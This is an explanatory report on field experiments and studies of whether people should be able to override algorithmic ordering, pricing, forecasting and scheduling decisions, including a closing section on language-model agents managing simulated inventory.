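
The more advanced algorithm estimated how the supplier would respond to each order size, so its orders accounted for the longer wait. Its designers combined deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves a decision rule by trial and error, with fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each side repeatedly chooses its best response to the other's past behaviour. Its advantage over the buyers therefore came partly from information about suppliers, not only from the absence of panic. Buyers might also have ordered less if they had seen the same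 estimates, and a company could test that before removing its buyers.

The algorithms mainly handled slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes rather than toilet paper, to use Xin's example. Before the change, one buyer might manage thousands of products, many of which rarely sold, so the algorithms were compared with buyers who could give each product very little attention. By November 2021, algorithms restocked more than half of Tmall's products, including all the slow-moving ones, and the number of products per buyer had fallen by 70%. Buyers could spend the time they saved on best-sellers, and they were still needed for products with frequent promotions and price changes, which require coordination with the marketing staff.

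Chicago Booth doesn't report how Alibaba divided the products between buyers and algorithms. If the company gave the algorithms the products that suited them, the results are weak evidence about best-sellers, where a mistake costs more and buyers watch more closely.

Alibaba has since extended automatic ordering to best-sellers, but the newer evidence compares algorithms with other algorithms. In the system that *DeepStock* describes, a neural network sets a target stock level for each product, and

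order = target − (stock on hand + stock on the way), or zero if that is negative.

Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, says this structure keeps the software from placing large orders when the warehouse is already full. In a pilot in July 2024, Alibaba used the new algorithm for 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, these products' stockout rate fell by 0.83%, and the average time they spent in stock fell by 9.5 days. But Alibaba had picked products with known problems, some of which would probably have improved anyway.

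After the main rollout in April 2025, the researchers compared actual results with a simulation of the older methods. Imported goods spent one day less in stock and domestic goods two days less, with no noticeable change in stockouts. Domestic best-sellers improved most, by about four days. These figures are more representative than the pilot's, although they depend on the simulation. The researchers also found that stock of imported goods turned over 20% faster in July and August 2025 than a year earlier. They chose those months because they have no major promotions, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the weeks when a wrong order can do the most damage.

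### Which car parts to keep on the shelf

A single car model can have about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and drivers rarely wait for a part that is out of stock. For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a US retailer of replacement car parts whose software selects underperforming products to remove from each store. Its forecasts use data such as local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. The retailer's buyers could veto a removal and did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*.

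For 12 months, the retailer ignored the buyers' vetoes in randomly chosen stores and followed them in the others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the vetoes were 5.77% less profitable. The vetoes raised profitability by more than 23% on products in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

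Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the buyers' success with new products to their contact with manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to the dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts directly from manufacturers. The retailer therefore has no sales history for these parts, but the manufacturers already know how well they are selling. Buyers often talk to manufacturers and can ask about these sales, but the software had no access to those conversations.

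The two percentages show how much a general ban on vetoes can cost. Suppose growth-stage products would bring in 10% of profit if the retailer always followed the software. Vetoes raise the profit from those products by 23%, so they must reduce profit on everything else by about 9% for the overall loss to be 5.77%. A retailer that allowed vetoes only on growth-stage products would then earn 2.3% more than one that allowed none. Its managers would have no reason to look for this gain without the breakdown by product age.

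The trial covered only vetoes, which kept parts on the shelf, so the results don't show whether buyers are good at choosing order quantities or adding new parts. Stock in this industry also turns over only about once a year, so a part that the buyers saved had roughly one chance to sell during the trial. Keeping a part that sold in the fourteenth month would have counted as a mistake.

### Prices at Zalando

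Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, uses software to price most of its products but lets staff override it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the pricing pipeline and two trials. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

Each week, a forecasting model predicts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. The optimiser then chooses a discount between 0% and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Fixed limits, called guardrails, cap the discount and the change in price from one week to the next. Without them, the optimiser's curse could lead to an extreme price that the company has rarely charged.

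Category managers, who each specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the software's price and can propose a bigger discount but not a smaller one. Their discount is the same in every country. Pricing managers approve the proposals in batches that may contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country. At the time of the study, overrides affected about 7% of prices. These products brought in 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit.

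To limit the risk, Zalando began with the half of the overrides that it expected to do worst, based on the predicted difference in profit margin between the software's price and the manager's. For 15 days, it blocked these overrides in randomly chosen groups of similar products and let them through in the others. Grouping similar products mattered because a shopper who found one coat too expensive might otherwise buy a similar one from the comparison group, which would exaggerate the effect of the price. The category managers didn't know about the trial, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries.

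In the second trial, which lasted 13 days, Zalando blocked all overrides for a random part of an assortment of about 650,000 products in eight countries.

| Effect of blocking overrides | First trial: overrides ranked in the bottom half | Second trial: products with an override | Second trial: whole assortment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Up by about a third | Up by about 15% | Almost unchanged |
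| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −5.5% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −3.7% (could be chance) |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (could be chance) | −3.6% (could be chance) |

The 237% rise looks so large partly because profit on these products was already close to zero. When Huelden and colleagues split the products into a better-ranked and a worse-ranked half, one half was losing money with the overrides in place and the other was making a profit. The trial is good evidence that the company could identify harmful overrides in advance, but it provides no evidence about the better half of the full ranking, which Zalando had left out.

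Overrides may have been useful on average in the second trial. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of blocking them runs from a 29% fall in profit to a 4% rise for products with an override, and from a 9% fall to a 2% rise for the whole assortment. The average also combines good and bad overrides. Blocking those in the better half of the ranking cut profit by 32%, while blocking the rest raised it by about 10%, although that gain could be due to chance.

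Huelden and colleagues therefore recommend a filter that lets promising overrides through and blocks the rest. They suspect that these overrides work because managers can go beyond the guardrails. For example, a manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion can cut its price by more than the weekly limit allows. The company has more reason to make the larger cut if the forecast also favours it.

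A filter like this could improve results in an ordinary week but fail in an emergency, because it uses the company's own forecasts to rank overrides. If the forecast for a product is badly wrong, the ranking for that product is likely to be wrong too, and the filter may block the correction.

Both trials were also too short to show what happened to the unsold goods. Suppose a retailer has 100 jackets that cost €40 each. At the manager's price of €45, it sells 30 in two weeks and makes €150. At the software's price of €60, it sells ten and makes €200, so the software appears to do better. But if no more jackets sell before a final clearance at €20, the 20 extra jackets left over at the software's price lose another €400. Those jackets might instead sell later at a good price, and the two-week profit would be the same €200 in either case.

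### Demand forecasts for an online retailer in China

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) measured forecast errors instead of profit for 1,888 products that a multinational consumer goods company supplied to one of China's largest online retailers. The forecasting process had six steps, including estimating each region's share of demand and weighing the supplier's forecast against the retailer's.

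The researchers randomly assigned 873 products to full automation. Forecasters could intervene in the two main steps for 746 others and took part in all six steps for the remaining 269. The last group was smaller to limit the 15 forecasters' workload. Each product stayed in its group for 50 weeks.

| Average forecast error | New products, 2 weeks ahead | Established products, 2 weeks ahead | New products, 13 weeks ahead | Established products, 13 weeks ahead |
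|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| People in two steps | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 1.35 |
| People in all six steps | 1.99 | 0.55 | 2.23 | 0.78 |

Lower figures are better. The researchers measured error differently at the two horizons, so a two-week figure can't be compared with a 13-week one. They counted a product as new for its first six months on the market.

People helped most with long-range forecasts for established products, where taking part in every step halved the error. Revilla and colleagues suggest that forecasters recognise unusual events more easily when they know a product's normal pattern, and that people looking far ahead pay more attention to the long-run average and less to last week's sales. For new products, full human involvement more than doubled the error in both short-range and long-range forecasts. In short-range forecasts for established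 products, a limited role worked best, perhaps because people who review every step also make small changes in response to random variation.

The researchers analysed only the last of the 50 weeks, which weakens this evidence. That week fell in April 2020, when China was just emerging from its first pandemic lockdowns. Forecasters who followed the news may have had an unusual advantage, or the strange sales figures may have misled them more than usual. People's worst results, which were on new products, also come from a small sample. About 27% of all the products were new, so if the share was similar in the group with full human involvement, that group had only about 70 new products.

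A smaller forecast error doesn't always mean a higher profit, either. For the umbrella shop in the first section, ordering ten too few costs up to four times as much as ordering ten too many. A forecaster who tended to predict slightly too much demand could have a larger average error and still earn the shop more money.

### Why people helped with some products and not others

A person who changes a forecast can improve it only if the change is related to the software's mistake. Write *d* for the amount by which actual demand exceeds the software's forecast, and *a* for the amount the person adds. The error is *d* before the change and *d* − *a* after it, so the average squared error falls only if

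average of *a* × *d* > half the average of *a*².

If the changes are unrelated to the software's errors and are as often up as down, the left-hand side is zero and the changes make the forecasts worse. A change in the right direction can also make a forecast worse if it is too large. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas and customers want 120. A person who adds 10 or 30 cuts the error from 20 to 10, but one who adds 50 increases it to 30.

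People therefore need information that the software lacks and a sense of how much it matters. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) similarly concludes from earlier research that human adjustments can help when the algorithm's forecast is poor or when people have important knowledge that it lacks, but that the benefit depends heavily on the setting. The car-parts buyers had such knowledge about new parts. But they vetoed more than half of all the removals the software proposed, and they are unlikely to have had such knowledge about that many parts.

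The car-parts buyers made their best decisions on new products, while the forecasters in China made their worst on them. The type of decision may explain the difference. A buyer who hears from a manufacturer that a part is selling well knows enough to keep it on the shelf. A forecaster who hears the same about a new shampoo must still estimate how many bottles will sell in a particular week, and a general impression that it will sell well can lead to a large overestimate. The comparison is loose because the two studies also differ in industry, country and measure of success.

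Some of the harm from overrides came from crude tools. A Zalando manager who wanted to discount a coat that was selling badly in Spain had to lower its price in Sweden too. When the company blocked overrides, prices varied more between countries because the software's prices stayed in place. Managers might have done better if they could have discounted in one country at a time, although they would have had many more prices to consider. The trials didn't test this option, so they can't show how much of the loss came from poor judgement rather than the tools.

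Whether overrides look harmful also depends on how success is measured. Zalando's overrides always lowered prices, so customers gained part of what the company lost. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over its decisions. Earlier experiments, in which researchers decided who would use an algorithm, had found that pricing algorithms can raise market prices. When participants could choose, the effect was much smaller and in some cases reversed. A company that looks only at its own profit would count the lower prices as a cost of human control.

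Other recent trials test software that only gives advice. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) reports on a chain that introduced recommended orders in some stores and left the others unchanged. The stores with recommendations began to reorder while they had more stock left. A trial like this can show whether advice changes what staff do, but to find out whether the advice should be final, the chain would have to prevent staff from changing the recommended orders in some stores.

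### Should the software's decision be final?

If overrides lose money overall and the company can't tell the good ones in advance, a ban is the best simple rule, even if the software doesn't do better on every product. A ban also saves the staff time spent on overrides. The car-parts retailer would have gained from one even though its buyers were very good with new parts. If the company can tell the good overrides in advance, by the age of the product or a ranking like Zalando's, it can do better still by banning only the rest.

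This argument concerns average results during a trial. A company that permanently removes the override also has to consider faults that occur once in several years. Suppose a serious fault occurs at random, on average once every five years.

| Trial | Length | Chance of at least one such fault during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando, both trials together | 28 days | 1.5% |
| Consumer goods in China | 50 weeks | 17% |
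| Car parts | 12 months | 18% |
| Alibaba | 16 months | 23% |

Even the longest trial would probably miss a rare fault, which can still outweigh the usual gain. If banning overrides adds €1 million a year to profit but creates a 2% chance each year of a €100 million loss that a person would have prevented, the ban loses the company an average of €1 million a year. A one-year trial would still show a gain 98 times out of 100.

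People can also fail in rare events. Panic buying is expensive, and a company that tested its buyers only in calm months would miss it. Unusually, the Alibaba trial ran through real disruptions, and the algorithms did better in them. This is the best evidence against the assumption that people should take over in a crisis. But the designers had anticipated this kind of crisis and built the suppliers' delays into the model, so the result doesn't extend to problems they hadn't thought of, such as corrupted product data or a fault in the ordering software.

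People also kept more control in these trials than the word "final" implies. Alibaba's buyers still ordered the best-sellers and dealt with suppliers. Zalando's managers set the revenue target and the guardrails, and the car-parts buyers still made the decisions for the comparison stores. Managers could presumably have ended any of these trials if the results had become alarming. The trials therefore support removing a person's power to change an individual price or order, but not removing the power to stop the system or dismissing everyone who could do the work without it.

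The benefits may also shrink once a ban covers every product, because the software would then get sales data only for prices it had chosen. During the Zalando trials, the managers' discounts in the comparison group still supplied data on other prices. A company can keep some of this information by still allowing overrides on a small random sample of products, which would also show whether people had begun to do better than the software.

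## Studies of whether people notice and correct a bad forecast or schedule

An override protects a company only if the person using it can tell a bad output from a good one. That person can let a bad output through or replace a good one, and the field experiments mostly measured the combined effect of both mistakes. To separate them, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong. They can check demand forecasts against the company's later sales records. In two other studies, researchers knew because they had planted the bad advice themselves or because a software fault had produced it.

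### How planners change demand forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. Software produced each forecast, and planners could change it, usually at a meeting with marketing, sales and production staff. The companies kept both versions, so the researchers could compare both with actual sales. On average, planners' changes improved accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

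*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer's changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. It also gives the forecast errors below, measured before and after the changes as percentages of actual sales.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Number | Average error | Median error | Changed in the wrong direction |
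|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

Lowering a forecast improved its accuracy at all four companies. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose, because some of the raised forecasts were far too high.

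Whether a planner changed a forecast in the right direction is a simple test of whether they had noticed a real error, even if they misjudged its size. Guessing would be right about half the time. At the manufacturers, relatively small increases were in the right direction 55% of the time, and larger ones 74% of the time. For decreases, the figures were 63% and 79%.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that planners make large changes to a forecast only when they have a good reason, because such changes take some courage. Many small changes seem to have had no good reason. Planners found explanations for random movements in the sales graphs, and a consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, before they get tired.

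Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor results of upward changes, saying planners expected too much of promotions and heard from enthusiastic colleagues in sales. They calculate that banning upward changes would have raised the average improvement from 3.6 percentage points to over 20, but the higher figure appears to be the average for lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the improvement would be about nine points, still two and a half times the actual 3.6.

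The manufacturers' planners also missed some bad forecasts. The forecasts they left unchanged had a median error of 13.6% but an average error of 60.5%, so a minority must have been very wrong. Using the previous month's sales as the forecast would have reduced the average error to 37.5%. The planners had those sales figures, at least in provisional form, when they approved the forecasts.

The retailer's figures make its planners' judgement look worse than it was. Fildes and Goodwin found that many of these planners were estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the busiest weeks, rather than the most likely sales, but still called the result a forecast. This is dangerous if an optimiser uses the number, because the optimiser adds its own safety margin. The umbrella shop in the first section, for example, orders 130 umbrellas when demand is equally likely to be anything from 51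 to 150. If a planner who fears running out raises the whole forecast by 30, the software orders 160, which is more than the shop could sell.

Experienced forecasters let stock availability targets influence their forecasts even when they know they are supposed to predict the most likely demand. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which participants did this despite clear instructions. In their own experiment, with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, a high target was especially likely to raise forecasts when there was a sales promotion.

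### Whether planners know something the software doesn't

Planners usually justify changing a forecast by saying they have information the software lacks. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, tested this on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They found that changes typically improved the forecasts for just over half of the products, and found little evidence that planners had made good use of information unavailable to the software. Planners seemed to respond more to irrelevant cues. A statistical correction for the planners' usual bias improved the adjusted forecasts, so at least some of their mistakes were predictable.

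*Judgmental forecast adjustments over different time horizons*, by Fahimnia and colleagues, covers more than 307,200 forecast changes in eight business cases. It reports that planners make more and larger changes closer to the sale, when they should know more, but that these late changes don't consistently improve accuracy.

People sometimes add information. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises a study of a large retailer whose managers improved forecasts when there was little sales history or unusual uncertainty. In the convenience stores that Li and colleagues studied, managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the software recommended. They said in interviews that they expected increases in demand that the software hadn't yet detected. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment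 at a spare-parts chain in which letting merchants change the inputs to the ordering algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average.

Whether raising or lowering a forecast improves it depends on the pressures on the person making the change. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes what appears to be the same large retailer. When its managers overrode the model for company-owned stores, only 7% of their changes were downward. For independent stores, whose owners preferred to stock less, the figure was 37%, and managers often left out products that would probably have sold. But at the manufacturers, lowering a forecast usually helped, probably because colleagues there pushed for higher numbers and a planner needed real evidence to go lower. A company that banned upward changes everywhere because of the manufacturers' results could therefore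 block changes that would have helped.

### Overrides that come from habit

People also override software without noticing an error in it. At Zara, a manager in each country sets the clearance prices. A 2008 pilot suggested that following pricing software could raise clearance revenue by 5.8%, but managers at first ignored much of the software's advice. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of the software's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. A common override was to cut a price that the software recommended leaving unchanged.

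Before the software arrived, managers usually cut a price when the remaining stock wouldn't sell by the end of the season at the current rate. This can lose money. If a shop can sell either 60 of its last 100 coats at €50 or all of them at €25, it earns €3,000 at the higher price and €2,500 at the lower one. The managers' reports showed stock and the speed of sales prominently, and managers kept responding to those figures after the software arrived. For each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out, the chance of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points.

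With each additional price to set for a type of clothing, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the heavier workload led the first group to fall back on their old rule, which also reduced the number of separate prices, and the second to leave the harder problem to the software. Neither response depends on whether the software was wrong.

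Zara tried to change this by altering the screen. In 2011 it began showing managers how much revenue they were earning relative to the original value of their stock, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the previous year's figure for comparison. Franchise managers then followed about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations, compared with the trend among managers of Zara's own stores. The increase was largest, at 15 points, among those who had followed the fewest. Because Zara changed the screen everywhere at once, this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It also doesn't show that managers became better at recognising bad recommendations.

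The only available evidence on staff schedules is a press account. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, citing Business Insider, reports that warehouse managers repeatedly overrode an AI system for planning labour and found loopholes to add staff hours. They thought the warehouse was too changeable for the software and feared that too few workers would hurt their area's productivity. They may have been right about the work, or protecting their own results at the company's expense. Amazon would have to compare costs and output with and without the extra hours to tell which.

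### Nurses who received deliberately bad advice

In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues tested whether experts could recognise bad scheduling advice. They built a simulation of a Boston hospital's labour ward and trained an algorithm on more than 3,000 decisions that seven experienced nurses had made in it. Fifteen other nurses then used the simulation. Whenever a patient arrived, the software recommended a ward, bed and nurse, and the participant could accept the recommendation or choose something else.

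Each nurse took part in one session with good recommendations, where the software suggested the option it ranked highest, and one with bad recommendations, where it suggested the option it ranked lowest. Some of the bad recommendations were impossible to carry out, while others were possible but poor, such as giving a new patient to a busy nurse when another had more time. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88.4%) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88.2%).

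Some of the rejected advice was classed as good but wasn't. The nurses made a better decision by keeping one room for patients who might need its heart-monitoring equipment, which the software had no information about.

The test was easier than supervising a real pipeline, because the bad advice was about as bad as the software could make it. The bad advice also came in a separate session, so a nurse who had seen two absurd recommendations had reason to distrust the third. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay and colleagues, 2018) describes a related experiment in which the quality of the advice changed partway through. Participants appeared to adjust better to the change when the adviser had a physical body.

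Bad outputs are also much rarer in normal operation than in this test, where half of the advice was bad. Suppose a reviewer as accurate as the nurses checks 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are bad.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 good recommendations | 8,749 | 1,151 |
| 100 bad recommendations | 12 | 88 |

The reviewer catches most of the bad recommendations, but about 93% of the recommendations they reject are good. The review is worthwhile only if letting through a bad recommendation does more than 13 times as much harm as replacing a good one. That is plausible for a patient's care or a $100 million order, but not for an order for a box of socks. This may help explain how capable people can lower average profit in a field experiment and still be valuable when something goes badly wrong.

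### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a more realistic test. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, software began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports, computed from public records. If the predicted risk was above a certain level, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Officials later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the records, so the software sometimes showed the wrong score.

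De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the software's scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff chose to investigate 66% of all cases that the software flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. Of the cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The results of these visits support the hotline staff's judgement independently of the recalculated score.

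Predicting harm to a child is very different from predicting umbrella sales, but any automated pipeline could have the same kind of fault. A retailer's software, for example, might read a full warehouse as empty and order goods the company doesn't need. Researchers could hardly have planted wrong scores in real child-protection cases, but the fault produced errors of many sizes, mixed in with correct scores, and the professionals who saw them didn't know that anyone would study their response.

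De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff heard the call themselves, had the access and time to look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A planner who sees only the software's forecast has none of these advantages.

Even so, staff investigated more than half of the cases that the software had wrongly flagged. Correcting individual cases reduced the harm, but staff seem not to have discovered the fault, which remained in place. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found it if the screen had shown the inputs to the score, but might also have trusted that summary and stopped checking the records.

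### What happens when people only watch

The hotline staff's experience may not last, because new employees will learn the job with the score in front of them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on factories and cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they still expect a person to watch for failures and take over. Few people can watch a screen attentively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Their skills also fade without practice, yet taking over requires more skill than usual because something has gone wrong.

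Bainbridge also doubted that people could check the software's decisions as it made them. If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person in the time available, nobody can repeat the calculation quickly enough to confirm it. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The essay presents no experimental data, so it can't be used to predict how fast a company's planners will lose their skills. But it explains why early success with human supervision may depend heavily on experience people gained before automation.

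Automation bias is relying on software despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on software too much, and one in which having to answer for their decisions made them rely on it less. A planner who approves hundreds of orders in a morning works under time pressure and may never have to answer for an order the software proposed.

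### Giving up on a good algorithm

People can also trust software too little, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants could bet on their own forecasts or on an algorithm's, for example in predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They had seen it make mistakes and seemed to forgive it less readily than they would a person.

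Demand forecasts are almost always somewhat wrong, so planners who judge software by whether it errs will soon lose confidence in it. A better test is whether they would have forecast more accurately themselves. But showing people that their own judgment is less accurate doesn't always change their behaviour. In a 1995 laboratory study described by Fildes and colleagues, participants kept changing forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

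Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises research which found that managers react more strongly to poor forecasts from an AI system than from a traditional model. John Aloysius says this is because people "expect more from AI". However, participants made fewer changes as the algorithm improved, so they could recognise better performance. A company that replaces its forecasting software with an AI model could therefore see more unnecessary overrides after a few early mistakes, even if the new forecasts are better on average.

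People are more willing to use the software if they can change its answer slightly, according to Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, who cite Dietvorst's later work. Planners are poor at judging how far to raise a forecast, according to *Light-touch forecasting* (2025), which proposes a method that involves them as little as possible. In an online experiment, the method cut planning time by 38% and produced forecasts about as good as those from more traditional methods.

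De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where people could in principle check the answer at the time, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit, and algorithm aversion in predictions of the future. If the same pattern holds in business, planners will tend to change too many demand forecasts, while crew controllers will tend to accept too many rosters. Planners' records fit the prediction about planners, but there are no comparable records for crew controllers.

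### Which errors people are likely to notice

A person who has only the sales figures can recognise a large error quickly but may need months to recognise a small one. Suppose a product's weekly sales vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of *s* units, and the forecast is always too low by *b* units. A common rule of thumb is to treat an average error as real when it is at least twice as large as its own random variation, which after *n* weeks is *s*/√*n*. On average, that takes

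*n* = (2*s*/*b*)² weeks.

If *s* is 30 units, the waiting times are:

| Forecast too low by | Weeks of sales needed |
|---|---|
| 60 units | 1 |
| 30 units | 4 |
| 15 units | 16 |
| 10 units | 36 |

An error half as large takes four times as long to detect. A planner who changes the forecast after one disappointing week is therefore usually responding to chance, unless the error is very large. A planner with private information, such as news that a customer has cancelled a contract, can lower the forecast the same day without waiting for the sales figures. This may be another reason why large downward changes did so well.

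Such knowledge is useful only if the planner has time to apply it. The retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, or about 22 seconds per forecast if each worked 40 hours. The child-welfare study covers fewer than 12,000 reports over three years, each of which began with a phone call to a staff member. A company that wants its planners to catch errors as the hotline staff did would have to give them far fewer forecasts to check.

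Automation makes each of these conditions harder to meet. Each person usually has more decisions to oversee and less practice making them. As the software improves, its remaining ordinary errors also become smaller and harder to distinguish from chance. Staff who could override the software might therefore catch many mistakes in the first year but few in the tenth, even if the company never restricted overrides.

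## Simulated businesses run by language-model agents

A company can also let a language model decide what to order. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, so it can read a product description or a storm warning as well as sales figures, and might use some of the information that ordinary forecasting software lacks. Researchers call it an agent when it acts repeatedly and receives the results of its earlier actions. The agents in ForeFlight's Airflow platform only advise airline staff, but in a simulation researchers can let an agent carry out every decision with nobody correcting it.

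In a typical test, the agent runs one shop with one product. Each period, it sees the stock on hand, the deliveries on the way and past demand, and decides how much to order. Earlier orders then arrive, customers buy, and the simulation charges for storing what is left. Suppose a sale earns $4, storing a unit costs $1, and the shop has 120 units when customers want 100. The shop earns $400 from the 100 units it sells and pays $20 to store the other 20, for a profit of $380. Some tests score total profit, and others score the total cost of storage and shortages.

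### A formula, a language model and a person

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built a benchmark of 1,320 such tests. They generated demand with sudden jumps, trends or seasons for 720 of them, and took the demand for the other 600 from past sales of 200 products at the fashion chain H&M. The score is the profit divided by what a shop would earn if it served every customer and never stored anything. The shop above would score 380/400, or 0.95. A test that ends in a loss counts as zero, so the average scores don't show how large the losses were.

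The researchers compared four ways of choosing the order. A classical formula estimated demand from the record and ordered up to a target stock, as Alibaba's software does, with a cap on each order. A language model chose the order alone. In one combination, the model estimated demand and the formula computed the order. In the other, the formula recommended an order that the model could change. These are the average scores with Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

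| Method | All tests | Generated demand, reliable deliveries | H&M sales, reliable deliveries | Some orders late or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |
| Formula advises, model orders | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |

When deliveries were reliable, the model was most useful for forecasting. It could recognise a trend, or infer from a product description that swimwear sells in summer. But it was worse than the formula at calculating orders, especially when deliveries took four periods, and it sometimes mistook chance variation for a change in demand. When demand had no pattern, the formula scored 0.802 and the model 0.653.

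The ranking changed when each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock on the way. With a target of 400 units and 400 units of lost orders still counted, it would order nothing even if the shelves were empty. The model could often detect a lost order and replace it.

The model also barely responded to costs. As storage became cheaper relative to a missed sale, raising the newsvendor ratio from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% under the formula but only from 74% to 76% under the model. A shop with expensive storage would therefore have held far too much stock.

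Baek and colleagues then added people in a classroom experiment, in which 69 participants each played up to three games, with a different division of labour in each.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula, no person | 0.376 |
| Model, advised by the formula, no person | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the model | 0.534 |
| Model, with a person's general guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

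People who made the final decision did better than both automatic versions. They made most of their changes after jumps in demand, and in one game they raised orders because of missing deliveries that the model hadn't always detected. Baek and colleagues estimate that, depending on the product, at least 30% to 60% of participants did better with the model's advice than either they or the model would have done alone. When people instead gave the model general guidance every four periods, the score was slightly lower than with no guidance.

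Human review did better here than in most of the field experiments, but the task was easier. Participants managed one product at a time and read the model's reasons for each order. They also saw how many customers had wanted the product after it sold out, so they did not have to deal with censored demand. The models in the benchmark date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

### Four agents in one supply chain

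The Beer Game is a classroom exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player sees only their own part of the supply chain, and orders and deliveries take time. Human players usually produce a strong bullwhip effect, partly because they forget about goods they have ordered but not yet received.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with agents and ran each game 30 times with identical customer demand. Compared with student teams, average costs were 33% lower for GPT-5 mini and 77% lower for Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. Costs varied widely between runs.

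| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

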